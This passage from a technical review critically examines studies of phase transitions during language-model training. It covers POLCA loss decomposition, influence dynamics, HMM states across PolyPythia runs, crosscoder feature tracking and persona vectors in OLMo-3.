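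The second method divides the series into segments with different statistical behaviour, and it doesn't have to find a change. It found one in every test, which is better evidence of a change than the first method provides. Its dates also fit the proposed critical phase more closely, since 44 of the 67 are step 4,900 or step 6,850. But all 67 fall on five checkpoints, so the search was probably coarse, and two tests with the same date may have changed at different times. The two methods also give widely different dates. For a test of verbs such as "break", which can mean to cause something to break, CUSUM gives step 30,000 and segmentation gives step 8,200.

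The attention weights provide some separate evidence for a change at about this time. Their sizes were nearly identical across layers at first but began to diverge between steps 4,000 and 6,000. However, Manna and colleagues trained the model with only one random seed. Their listed settings also raise the learning rate over the first 32,000 steps, which is longer than the run. If those settings are right, the learning rate at step 350 was about 1 per cent of its intended maximum, which makes it hard to believe that 18 kinds of grammatical preference changed most sharply there.

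Even if all 67 change points are real, they could have far fewer causes. Manna and colleagues suggest that early in training the model behaves much like a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Such a model would wrongly prefer "Patrick is about to talk to" to "Patrick is irritating to talk to", because "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating" in a large collection of American English. By their informal assessment, word-pair frequencies predict the model's preference in 42 of the 44 tests they considered suitable for checking this idea. If they are right, learning common word pairs could by itself change the model's scores on dozens of grammar tests at once, raising some and lowering others.

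### Splitting the loss by token and direction

Grammar tests can reveal only the abilities that someone thought to test. Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA (projection oriented loss change allocation), a method that finds groups of tokens without needing a list of skills in advance. It can also assign one token to several transitions, for example when predicting that token requires two skills that the model learns at different times.

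They first tested it on a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters, which they trained to add three-digit numbers. In 247 + 385, the ones digits add up to 12, so the tens digit of the answer receives a carry. The model has to learn the four digit positions and also when to carry. The method has four steps:

1. **Choose directions.** A direction is a fixed combination of changes to all the weights. Every 200 training steps, the researchers compute the Hessian, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. They add the direction with the strongest curvature to their list, after removing any overlap with directions already on it. This gives 50 directions, all at right angles to each other. They later discard those along which the average loss did not fall.
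2. **Divide up the loss change.** Between two nearby checkpoints, they multiply the slope of a token's loss along a direction by the distance the weights moved along it, and add a small correction for curvature. The result is the part of the token's loss change that they attribute to that direction. Adding up these parts over training gives a curve called the projected loss.
3. **Group the tokens.** For each direction, they drop the tokens whose projected loss rose. A clustering algorithm then groups the remaining tokens by the similarity of their curves and leaves out those that fit no group.
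4. **Look for late breaks.** They apply the same break formula as Chen and colleagues to each token's curve. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average break time of its tokens comes after the overall loss has flattened, at step 1,000 in the addition task.

The second step can reveal movements whose effects on the loss cancel out. Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −0.5 along direction b and 0.3 along direction c, and the weights move by 0.2 along b and 0.3 along c. The first movement changes the loss by −0.10 and the second by +0.09. The token's loss falls by only 0.01, but its projected loss along each direction changes by about ten times as much.

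However, the division depends on the choice of directions. Turning the two axes by 45 degrees splits the same movement into −0.05 and +0.04. The total is still −0.01, but both parts are about half as large. A jump in a projected loss therefore depends on how the change is divided, and the model's prediction of the token may hardly have changed.

### What POLCA found in arithmetic and English

When Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups mostly matched the digit positions and did not separate tokens that received a carry from those that didn't. In the group with the most carries, 51 per cent of tokens received one. This is little better than chance, since about 47 per cent of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry when the digits are random. In the best POLCA group, 97 per cent of tokens received a carry, and the group contained about three quarters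 of the carry tokens that the algorithm had assigned to a group.

None of the groups based on ordinary loss had a hidden breakthrough, but 35.5 per cent of the POLCA clusters did. Several of these clusters may reflect the same movement of the weights, so they can't be counted as separate transitions.

The researchers then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. They kept the 26 of 30 directions along which the average loss fell. They gave a cluster a simple label if one or two parts of speech accounted for at least 70 per cent of its tokens, or of the words at a fixed position just before them. Twenty-two of the 26 directions had at least one cluster with such a label.

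Some of these clusters correspond to recognisable constructions. In one, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", from similar phrases such as items in a list, and the projected losses of the two kinds of phrase moved in opposite ways. Clusters based on ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

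A label shows that the tokens in a cluster have something in common, but the model could have learned that common feature gradually. For English, Kangaslahti and colleagues show examples of sudden changes in projected loss but don't report what percentage of clusters have hidden breakthroughs. The 22 out of 26 are directions with describable clusters, so this figure is not the English equivalent of the 35.5 per cent.

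### Whether noise could produce hidden breakthroughs

In the addition task, the break formula again returns a point for every curve, and the definition of a hidden breakthrough sets no minimum size for the change. If a curve were only random noise, its break could fall anywhere in the 10,000 steps of training. The average break for a cluster of such curves would be around step 5,000, far beyond the threshold of 1,000, so noise would count as a hidden breakthrough.

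A few noisy tokens could have the same effect. If 85 per cent of a cluster's tokens broke at step 200 and the rest at step 6,000, the average would be step 1,070. Also, when the loss is falling, the published formula finds the point where the fall levels off instead of where it begins, so a drop that started before step 1,000 and ended after it could qualify.

Clustering gives some protection, because unrelated noise in separate tokens would rarely produce 150 similar curves, the minimum cluster size in the addition task. But all tokens share the same movement of the weights, so a sudden random movement along one direction changes many projected losses at once. Dropping the tokens whose projected loss rose does not solve this. It removed 47 per cent of tokens per direction in arithmetic and 53 per cent in English, about what chance alone would remove.

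Kangaslahti and colleagues did compare POLCA with several alternatives on the addition task:

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss change for single weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| Squared slope along the Hessian directions | 0.664 | 28.4% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with shuffled checkpoints | 0.856 | 30.4% |
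| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

Random directions are the most useful control. They produced hidden breakthroughs in only 3.1 per cent of clusters, so the formula does not find late breaks in every set of projected losses. But the breakthroughs found along the Hessian directions could still reflect noise specific to those directions. The loss has the highest curvature along them, and the researchers note that training tends to oscillate along the steepest. They remove directions without an overall improvement, but the loss along a direction can oscillate and still improve overall. With random directions, the large improvements at the start of training may dominate the curves.

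Shuffling the checkpoints changed only the order in which the researchers collected the Hessian directions. The similar result of 30.4 per cent shows that the order matters little, but it is not evidence about noise.

A method can also do well on one column of results and poorly on the other. Random directions recovered carrying almost as well as POLCA but gave hardly any hidden breakthroughs. The squared slopes gave many hidden breakthroughs, but their best cluster had far fewer carries. Finding carries is therefore good evidence that the clusters reflect something the model learned, but weak evidence that the model learned it in a late jump.

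A stronger test would apply the whole procedure to artificial curves that have the same fluctuations but no jump. Another would repeat training with new seeds and check whether the curves for the same kinds of token break at similar times. Kangaslahti and colleagues report neither. Their results show that a smooth loss can hide concepts that a finer division recovers, and they include examples that look sudden. The results do not establish that about a third of the clusters underwent real transitions, and they give even less support to the claim that such transitions are everywhere.

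### Peaks in the influence of training data

A second kind of measurement might help confirm that a jump in a curve is real rather than noise. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), Lee, Smith and colleagues studied influence, which is how much the loss on one example would change if another training example were given more weight. They predicted that the influence between two examples, which researchers often treat as fixed, would change during training and could peak or reverse at a transition.

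Their measure resembles the susceptibilities that Baker and colleagues used, but it tracks whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. The prediction comes from Watanabe's theory, whose link to a single training run is still unproven. If a share p of the probability has moved from an old solution to a new one, the transition adds

p(1 − p) × (change in the first loss) × (change in the second loss)

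to the covariance of the two losses. Suppose both losses are lower by 2 in the new solution. The extra term is 0.19 when p is 5 per cent, rises to 1 at the halfway point, and is back to 0.19 at 95 per cent. The peak should be highest for the pairs of examples whose losses change most, so it could also indicate what the model is learning. But the other part of the covariance changes too, so the total has a peak only under some conditions.

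The researchers first tested the prediction in a two-layer linear network, where the steps are known. The network learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Influence peaked as each new distinction formed. The dog example helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but interfered once it began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example gave a similar pattern. Removing the example for only 100 epochs at a time had the largest effect when its measured influence was strongest.

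For language models, they studied Pythia-14M. The public checkpoints were too far apart to track induction closely, so they trained a new copy and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. Influence between the repeated parts of different sequences rose sharply, peaked and then levelled off as induction heads formed. Influence between the unrepeated parts did not follow this pattern. The induction-head score began to rise slightly earlier, so the change in influence confirmed the transition but did not predict it.

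This test used a pattern the researchers had built to detect induction, a transition they already knew about. It is a useful check that the peak can occur in a language model, but it does not show how many unknown transitions a search for peaks would find, or how many peaks would occur without a transition.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the data affects the transition. In a model with 3 million parameters, they gave tokens in repeated patterns four times their usual weight for 500 steps. Doing so early in training delayed induction heads or prevented them from forming. Starting at step 2,000 made little difference at first. Starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the heads form as early as step 5,000, instead of around step 7,000.

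## Fifty Pythia training runs described by five states

Splitting a model's loss into smaller parts tends to raise the number of transitions. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) instead reduced each checkpoint of a whole language model to 14 numbers, then sorted the checkpoints of 50 training runs into five states.

The runs belong to Pythia, a family of language models that the research organisation EleutherAI released with their training data and checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and added nine runs with new random seeds to the existing one at each size. The seed determines the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches, and everything else stayed the same. Every run processed about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps of 2.1 million tokens each, and has 154 checkpoints.

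### Five states by choice

As Hu and colleagues had done for modular addition, the team fitted a hidden Markov model (HMM) to 14 statistics of the weights, with a separate HMM for each model size. The number of states is normally chosen with the Bayesian information criterion, but the team used five for every size so that they could compare sizes. Five was close to the best number for each.

The number five is therefore a setting of the study, not a result. The researchers do not report the best number of states for each model size. It could have been four for the smallest model and seven for the largest, with five scoring nearly as well for both, so the study cannot show that the number of states is independent of model size.

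The method is also insensitive to the number of components in a network. The 14 statistics summarise the whole network, so the HMM receives the same amount of data from a model with 410 million parameters as from one with 14 million. If a single attention head in a large model takes on a new role, the statistics hardly change.

In 48 of the 50 runs, the five states occurred in the same order, which gives four boundaries. The table shows the average training step of each boundary and how much it varied between seeds. The last row leaves out the two exceptional runs.

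| Parameters | First boundary | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
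| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

The paper's results section gives earlier times for the boundaries than its table does. It puts the first around step 1,000 and the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The discussion section puts the second and third between steps 10,000 and 100,000, which agrees with the table.

The boundaries hardly depend on the seed at the four smaller sizes, but they vary much more across the 410-million-parameter runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations, at least one of the eight remaining runs must have crossed the first boundary after step 39,000, although the average crossing is at step 18,000.

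As with CIFAR-100, the boundaries between states need not mark sudden changes. In the smallest model, the final four states last 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps, and steady drift would produce similarly even lengths. At the other model sizes the lengths are less even, ranging from 16,000 to 49,000 steps.

The similar timing may also come from the learning rate, which rises and then falls on the same schedule in all the runs and affects how far the weights move in each step. In the 160-million-parameter model, all ten runs crossed the first boundary at step 2,000, about when the learning rate stopped rising. Runs with a different schedule would show how much of the agreement comes from the shared schedule.

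The first state also contains some of the most important changes in training. Aoyama and colleagues' equation predicts that Pythia models form induction heads at about step 390. Van der Wal and colleagues associate these heads with step 1,000, still before the first boundary at every size. They also found that between steps 100 and 1,000 the models began to learn grammatical gender agreement and shifted suddenly towards a strong preference for male words such as "man". A monitor that tracked only state boundaries would have missed this shift.

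### Similar curves at every size

To test how the models represent language, the team also trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a property of the text from the model's internal activity. The seven properties included parts of speech, sentiment and topic. For each one, the team tracked how accurate the probe was, how efficiently the activity encoded the property, and how far the probe's directions turned between checkpoints.

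The curves were very similar across model sizes, with average correlations of 0.99 for accuracy, 0.98 for efficiency and 0.94 for turning. This is good evidence that small models follow broadly the same course as larger ones, at least up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000.

It is much weaker evidence about the number of transitions. Suppose one curve has 100 checkpoints and jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through. A second curve makes half of the jump five checkpoints earlier and the other half five checkpoints later. Their correlation is 0.95, although the second curve has twice as many jumps.

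From the probes and benchmark scores, van der Wal and colleagues describe two learning phases, an initial one from step 1,000 to 10,000 and a "critical" one from step 10,000 to 100,000. Another description of the same runs uses five states.

### Two runs that went wrong

The two exceptions were both 410-million-parameter runs. Their final accuracy on at least one benchmark was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and they were the only runs in which the loss spiked.

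Their state sequences were also abnormal. Both runs entered the third state early, then jumped to the fifth as the singular values of their weights became more spread out. They never made the usual move from the third state to the fourth. Later they returned to earlier states, including the one in which training begins, and their accuracy fell sharply. Each return adds a transition, so a failing run can have more of them than a successful one.

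These runs are a test of whether a model's states can give early warning of a drop in benchmark scores, because they departed from the usual sequence of states long before the drop. Van der Wal and colleagues counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used the counts to predict its final accuracy. Counts from complete runs explained 99 per cent of the variation between the ten 410-million-parameter models. Predictions from only the first part of each run failed, and became reliable only when the counts covered at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps (84 per cent of training).

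Several things could explain why the early departure did not help:

- **Normal timing varied widely.** The other eight runs entered the third state at step 35,000 on average, with a spread of 24,100 steps, so an early entry was not distinctive.
- **The counts ignore order.** They record how long a run spent in each state, but not whether it skipped a state or went back.
- **There were few failures to learn from.** Only two of the ten runs went wrong, and one was much worse than the other.

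The third point also weakens the result for complete runs. The paper lists what it calls a regression coefficient for each of the ten runs, but these numbers sum to zero and behave like predicted scores. If they are predicted scores, one outlier has a score of −2.80 and the other −0.57, and the first accounts for about four fifths of the variation, so the figure of 99 per cent depends largely on one very bad run. With ten runs and five states, even random counts would explain about 44 per cent of the variation on average.

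HMMs fitted to the models with 31, 70 and 160 million parameters worked almost as well on the complete 410-million-parameter runs, explaining 96 or 97 per cent of the variation, but the one fitted to the smallest model explained only 18 per cent. Developers might therefore be able to build a monitor from small runs, if the models aren't too small.

The researchers did not test an alarm that sounds at the first abnormal move, so the number of false alarms it would raise is unknown. A simple alarm for loss spikes would have picked out the same two runs, though perhaps later. Both alarms would have detected failed training, which is a different problem from a dangerous ability forming in a model that is training well.

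### Peaks in a model's output

Analyzing only the text a model produces gives a different count. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) had Pythia checkpoints continue the same prompts and measured how much the continuations changed during training. They used checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and generated 1,536 ten-token continuations of each prompt at each checkpoint.

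At each point between two checkpoints, they pooled the L checkpoints before it and the L checkpoints after it. They then computed

D = ½ Σ (p − q)² / (p + q),

where p and q are the probabilities of a continuation before and after the point, and the sum covers all continuations. D is 0 if the two groups behave identically and 1 if they have no continuations in common. A peak in D suggests a transition.

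Because the difference is squared, D is larger for abrupt changes than for gradual ones. If the probabilities of a prompt's two possible continuations go from 90 and 10 per cent to 10 and 90 per cent between two checkpoints, D is 0.64. If the same shift takes ten equal steps, D is at most 0.014 for each step. An HMM can divide both histories into states, but only the abrupt change would produce a high peak in D.

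With six checkpoints on each side (L = 6), Arnold and colleagues found a peak at the start of training and another around step 80,000. The first peak shows mainly that the outputs were changing fastest at the earliest point the method could measure, about step 5,500. The second may be related to a rapid change in the weights of one layer at about the same time. This second peak does not match the HMM boundaries, since no average in the table lies between steps 73,000 and 94,000.

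With L = 1 and very short prompts, such as "I" or "?", there were clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. But the researchers compared the checkpoints on either side of each peak and found that the model had almost returned to its earlier behaviour. They concluded that the peaks were isolated outliers, not transitions between lasting phases. A method that compared only neighbouring checkpoints would have flagged all three, while the wider window averaged out such brief changes.

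Some peaks also depended on the prompt. A monitor with many prompts could therefore find more changes than one with few.

### A change at step 256, or none

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) reports an earlier change. The index measures how abruptly information becomes readable as text passes through a model's layers. Rahbar trained probes at every layer and fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy. A high index means accuracy rises within a few layers rather than gradually.

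Rahbar measured the index at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models and applied PELT, a method that divides a series into statistically different segments and penalizes each extra one. In the 410-million-parameter model, PELT found one change point, at step 256. The index averaged 39.6 before it and 66.0 after.

This increase may come from a single bad measurement. At step 1,000 the index reached nearly 300, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed, and Rahbar considers this a likely artefact. Without that value, the other nine checkpoints from step 256 onward must average about 40, the same as before the change. The index did rise sharply at step 256, but the rise looks temporary, because from step 4,000 the index mostly stayed between 10 and 30, below its level at the start of training.

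PELT found no change point in the model with 1.4 billion parameters, although the model's index lay between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and near zero from step 4,000 onwards. Rahbar attributes the extreme early values to noisy curve fits. A count of zero change points can therefore mean that a series was too noisy or too short for the test, even if the network changed.

Another measure of the same model does show a jump. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) described the activity in each layer with two numbers. One measures how easily documents can be told apart, and the other how many directions the tokens within a document vary in. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of measurements from the later layers that fell in the region typical of trained models rose from almost zero to a large majority. They interpret this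 as a phase transition.

Even here, the number of transitions depends on which quantity is measured. The untrained network also fell in the region typical of trained models, so the share dropped early in training before it jumped. Counting both the drop and the jump gives two transitions. Song and colleagues count one, because the untrained network differed from trained models on a second quantity, how strongly each layer continues the movement of the layer before it. They followed only one model through training, so they cannot show that the jump becomes sharper as models get larger, as a stricter definition of a phase transition would require.

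### What the spacing of checkpoints allows anyone to see

Pythia's public checkpoints are step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. None falls between steps 256 and 512, so the jump that Song and colleagues found there could have taken ten steps or all 256, which cover half a billion tokens. It could also have been two smaller jumps.

After step 1,000, neighbouring checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their larger models between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a window that would contain only one Pythia checkpoint, at step 2,000. A change must last 3,000 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, to be certain of spanning at least three checkpoints. Shorter changes may show up as a difference between two checkpoints, but the checkpoints don't record how they unfolded.

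The choice of checkpoints also affects where a method is likely to find changes:

| Study | Checkpoints before step 1,000 | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Wal and colleagues | 11 of 154 | Four, with averages from step 2,000 to step 114,000 |
| Arnold and colleagues, L = 6 | At most one | Two peaks, at the start and near step 80,000 |
| Rahbar | 11 of 19 | One at step 256, or none in the larger model |
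| Song and colleagues | 5 of 19 | One between steps 256 and 512 |

An HMM gives every checkpoint equal weight. In *PolyPythias*, the first 512 steps contain only 7 per cent of the checkpoints, so a separate state for that period would do little to improve the overall fit. In Rahbar's series, the same steps contain more than half of the checkpoints, and only one checkpoint comes after step 64,000. PELT could not have placed a boundary there, because Rahbar required at least three checkpoints in each segment. The four studies also measured different quantities, so checkpoint spacing only partly explains why their results differ.

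More frequent checkpoints would settle some of these questions, but Lee and colleagues had to retrain a Pythia model to get them. Van der Wal and colleagues released the shuffled training data for their seeds, so others could repeat those runs with the same batches and save more checkpoints where a change seems to have occurred.

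## Models with billions of parameters: a few overall phases and many separate features

Summaries of a whole network, such as Pythia's five HMM states, still contain only a few stages as models grow. One such summary divides the training of models with up to 12 billion parameters into three phases. Researchers have also tracked thousands of learned features through the same kind of training run and found that they appear, change and fade at many different times.

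### Three phases in the geometry of representations

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many independent directions these lists vary in. They ran 15,000 pieces of text through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's activity at the final token of each piece. They then split the variation between texts into directions at right angles to each other. If direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of the variation, then

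effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give 2.6, and shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent give 1.2.

The loss fell almost steadily throughout training, but the effective rank changed direction twice:

- **Warmup.** While the learning rate was still rising, the effective rank collapsed. Early checkpoints repeated themselves regardless of context.
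- **Expansion.** The effective rank then grew by a factor of two to three.
- **Compression.** Variation became concentrated in the strongest directions, and the effective rank fell again.

The sequence appeared in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. It also appeared in the intermediate layers, so counting each layer separately would mostly count the same two turning points again.

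Li and colleagues identified the phases by where the curves rise and fall, without a formal rule for how large a change must be to count. They saw signs of a further expansion and compression late in the training of OLMo-2 7B, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion. Counting every reversal could give this model five phases, while ignoring small reversals would give three.

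They also reproduced the three phases in a small linear model, which let them look for the cause. The compression phase appeared only when some classes were more common than others, as some words are in text, and the model had fewer internal dimensions than classes. When they removed either condition, the effective rank kept growing after the warmup. In this model, the number of phases therefore depended on the data and the architecture.

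Abilities improved on different schedules. In Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, predictions most closely resembled the statistics of short phrases in the training data towards the end of the expansion phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, then rose suddenly, with most of the gain during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, which has multiple-choice science questions, improved through both phases. The researchers describe these links between phases and abilities as mainly correlational.

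Further training after pretraining can add phases. In Tülu 3.1, which starts from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the effective rank rose during the first two training methods, one using example answers and the other human preferences. It fell during the third, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The three methods therefore produced two phases, if phases are counted by whether the effective rank rises or falls.

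### The same number of phases at different times

Another measure also gives three phases, but with different boundaries. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preferred correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". In Pythia, the probability of the correct forms was flat at first, began to rise before about 100 million tokens, and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. By the end of training, the models favoured the correct form by a factor of roughly 30 to 35.

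The similarity between each word's internal representation and its final state also stayed flat at first, then rose and levelled off. But in Pythia the rise began well after 1 billion tokens and ended after 100 billion. OLMo-3 7B plateaued at 10 to 100 billion tokens for word forms and at about 2 trillion for representations.

Both measures have three phases because any S-shaped curve has a flat start, a rise and a flat end. Putting both sets of boundaries on one timeline would give four boundaries and five stages, and adding the turning points in effective rank would give more. A whole network can therefore appear to have few stages simply because researchers followed only one curve.

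### How a crosscoder follows a feature

A model's activity at one token mixes many features. Researchers often separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and describes each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of those directions. Autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint would not list the same features in the same order. Matching the entries afterwards is unreliable because dictionaries trained with different random seeds learn partly different features, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out.

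A sparse crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for all checkpoints at once:

1. **Encode.** All the checkpoints process the same text. For each token, the crosscoder combines their activity and gives each feature a single strength, which is zero for most features.
2. **Decode.** Each checkpoint has its own direction for every feature. Multiplying these directions by the shared strengths and adding them up gives an approximation of that checkpoint's activity.
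3. **Penalise.** Training reduces the error of the approximation plus a penalty. The penalty grows with each feature's strength multiplied by the length of its direction at each checkpoint.

If a checkpoint lacks a feature, a long direction there would add to the penalty without improving the approximation, so training shrinks the direction almost to zero. For example, lengths of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 1 over five checkpoints would show a feature forming between the second and the fourth.

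Only the shape of this curve is meaningful. Its height is arbitrary because doubling all of a feature's lengths and halving its strengths leaves the approximation unchanged. A minor feature can have the same curve as an important one and would add just as much to a count of transitions.

### When features appear

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the untrained network, dropped and recovered suddenly around step 128, and then faded. Others began to form mainly around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. A few appeared only late in training.

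In Pythia-160M, the second pattern was concentrated early in training. Most of these features stayed above a minimum length in more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints, or at least 20. Only 20 checkpoints come from step 2,000 or later, so most of the features must have passed the minimum by step 2,000, in the first 1.4 per cent of training.

Counting each feature separately could give thousands of transitions in this short period, while a summary of the whole dictionary would show one. There is some reason to treat them as one event, because around step 1,000 most features also turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions, then rotated only slowly. Ge and colleagues describe training as two phases, one of learning statistics and one of learning features.

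They also measured how long each feature took to peak after it first appeared. The times varied widely, and they conclude that some features form abruptly and others gradually. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so it is hard to tell whether features that formed in that interval did so abruptly or gradually.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) also reports an early burst. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, features emerged, died and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than afterwards. Because the later period is 99 times as long, it would still contain about 71 per cent of the changes at those rates. The paper also identifies about 50 stable features that are already largely fixed by the end of the burst. Removing these together did far more damage than removing the same number of other features. Counting only features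 this important would reduce the total from thousands to dozens.

Measuring features instead of attention heads can also give a very different date for induction. In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues found that features for the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that respond to repeated sequences, as induction heads do, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The equation from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads form in Pythia around step 390. Both dates may be right, since a head can begin to find the correct earlier token long before a middle layer has a distinct feature for repetition. But by the feature measure, induction would arise 25 to 250 times later and have many separate onsets.

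More complex features tended to peak later, but the link was modest. When a language model rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features, the correlation with peak time was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

### Changes after accuracy has levelled off

A feature can form without affecting the task a researcher cares about, so in *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) estimated how much each feature helped a model choose a verb that agreed with its subject. They studied Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each, and trained each crosscoder on two or three checkpoints where accuracy or internal activity had changed markedly.

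In Pythia 1B, accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to more than 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level for the rest of training. The researchers compared each feature's effects at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens by dividing each one by the sum of all three. For example, effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 become 10, 30 and 60 per cent.

Many of the 100 most influential features mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered almost exclusively at one of the two. A detector of compound nouns had nearly all its effect at 4 billion tokens, and a detector of prepositions had 99 per cent of its effect at 286 billion. Accuracy was equal at both points, so a count of stages based on accuracy would miss this turnover.

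Some features do not persist after they appear. A feature that detects the word fragment "man" had 52 per cent of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 1 per cent at 4 billion and 46 per cent at 286 billion. If every gain and loss counts as a transition, this feature went through at least two after it first appeared. Three checkpoints can't show when these changes happened or whether they were sudden, and Bayazit and colleagues warn that their conclusions may depend on which checkpoints they chose. The percentages also don't measure the absolute size of the effects, so a large percentage change can correspond to a small change in what the model does.

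In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, detectors shared between languages tended to replace detectors for single languages. If an English detector and a French one merge, the change could be counted as one merger, or as two disappearances and one appearance.

### The size of the dictionary

The number of features in a crosscoder has an upper limit that researchers set before training it:

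| Study | Model | Dictionary size | Checkpoints per crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 98,304 | 32 |
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | 32,768 | 32 |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, BLOOM 1B | 16,384 | 2 or 3 |

The smallest model has the largest dictionary, so comparing the totals would make small models appear to learn more features than large ones. One likely reason for the difference in dictionary size is the memory and computation a crosscoder needs. Pythia-160M represents each token with 768 numbers, so a crosscoder with 98,304 features and separate encoder and decoder weights for 32 checkpoints has about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model itself. For Pythia-6.9B, which uses 4,096 numbers per token, even the smaller dictionary requires about 8.6 billion weights.

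Ge and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reproduced the models' activity more accurately while using fewer features at a time. Accuracy is therefore a reason to keep enlarging the dictionary, but researchers can't use it to determine when they have found the true number of features.

A larger dictionary can divide one feature into several. A small one might have a single entry for plural nouns, while a larger one has separate entries for people, animals and tools. If the model learns all plural nouns at step 3,000, we would count one transition with the small dictionary and three with the larger one. Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder is unlikely to split a feature because doing so wastes space, though they found rare cases among very active features. Their argument applies to near-duplicates within one dictionary, so it does not settle how finely a dictionary of a given size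 should divide a concept.

The number of features needed also depends on what they are for. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026), Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues broke the activity of seven models into parts at successive checkpoints. They then put only some of the parts back into the model and tested what still worked. Preserving the model's predictions required a substantially smaller share of the parts than reconstructing its activity. They treat any such breakdown as a hypothesis to test, because its parts may not be the model's own concepts.

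The early burst is better supported than any total count because two studies found it, covering three sizes of Pythia model between them. Repeating the analysis with several dictionary sizes and new random seeds for the crosscoder would show whether the timing of features is as sensitive to these choices as their number is.

### Persona directions in OLMo-3 and Apertus

Researchers can avoid choosing a dictionary size by naming the concepts in advance. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four such concepts through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B: evil, sycophantic (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), impolite and humorous behaviour.

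For each behaviour, the researchers described a character who showed it and one who showed the opposite, and had the model continue stories about them. They kept only coherent continuations that matched the description. The difference between the average internal activity in the two sets gave a direction, called a persona vector. They added this vector to the model's activity while it answered neutral prompts, and measured how much more strongly the answers showed the behaviour.

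Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or about 13 billion of 5.9 trillion tokens. The same number of tokens would be more than 4 per cent of a Pythia run, so whether a transition counts as early can depend on how long training continues afterwards.

The four behaviours emerged at different times. The effect of the evil direction reached its maximum by about 12 billion tokens, while the effect of the humorous direction had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers conclude that each behaviour has its own onset, so testing more behaviours would probably reveal more onsets. The evil direction forms during ordinary training on text that includes evil characters, and it remained usable after the developers trained the model to be a helpful assistant. Its appearance alone is therefore not a sign that training has gone wrong.

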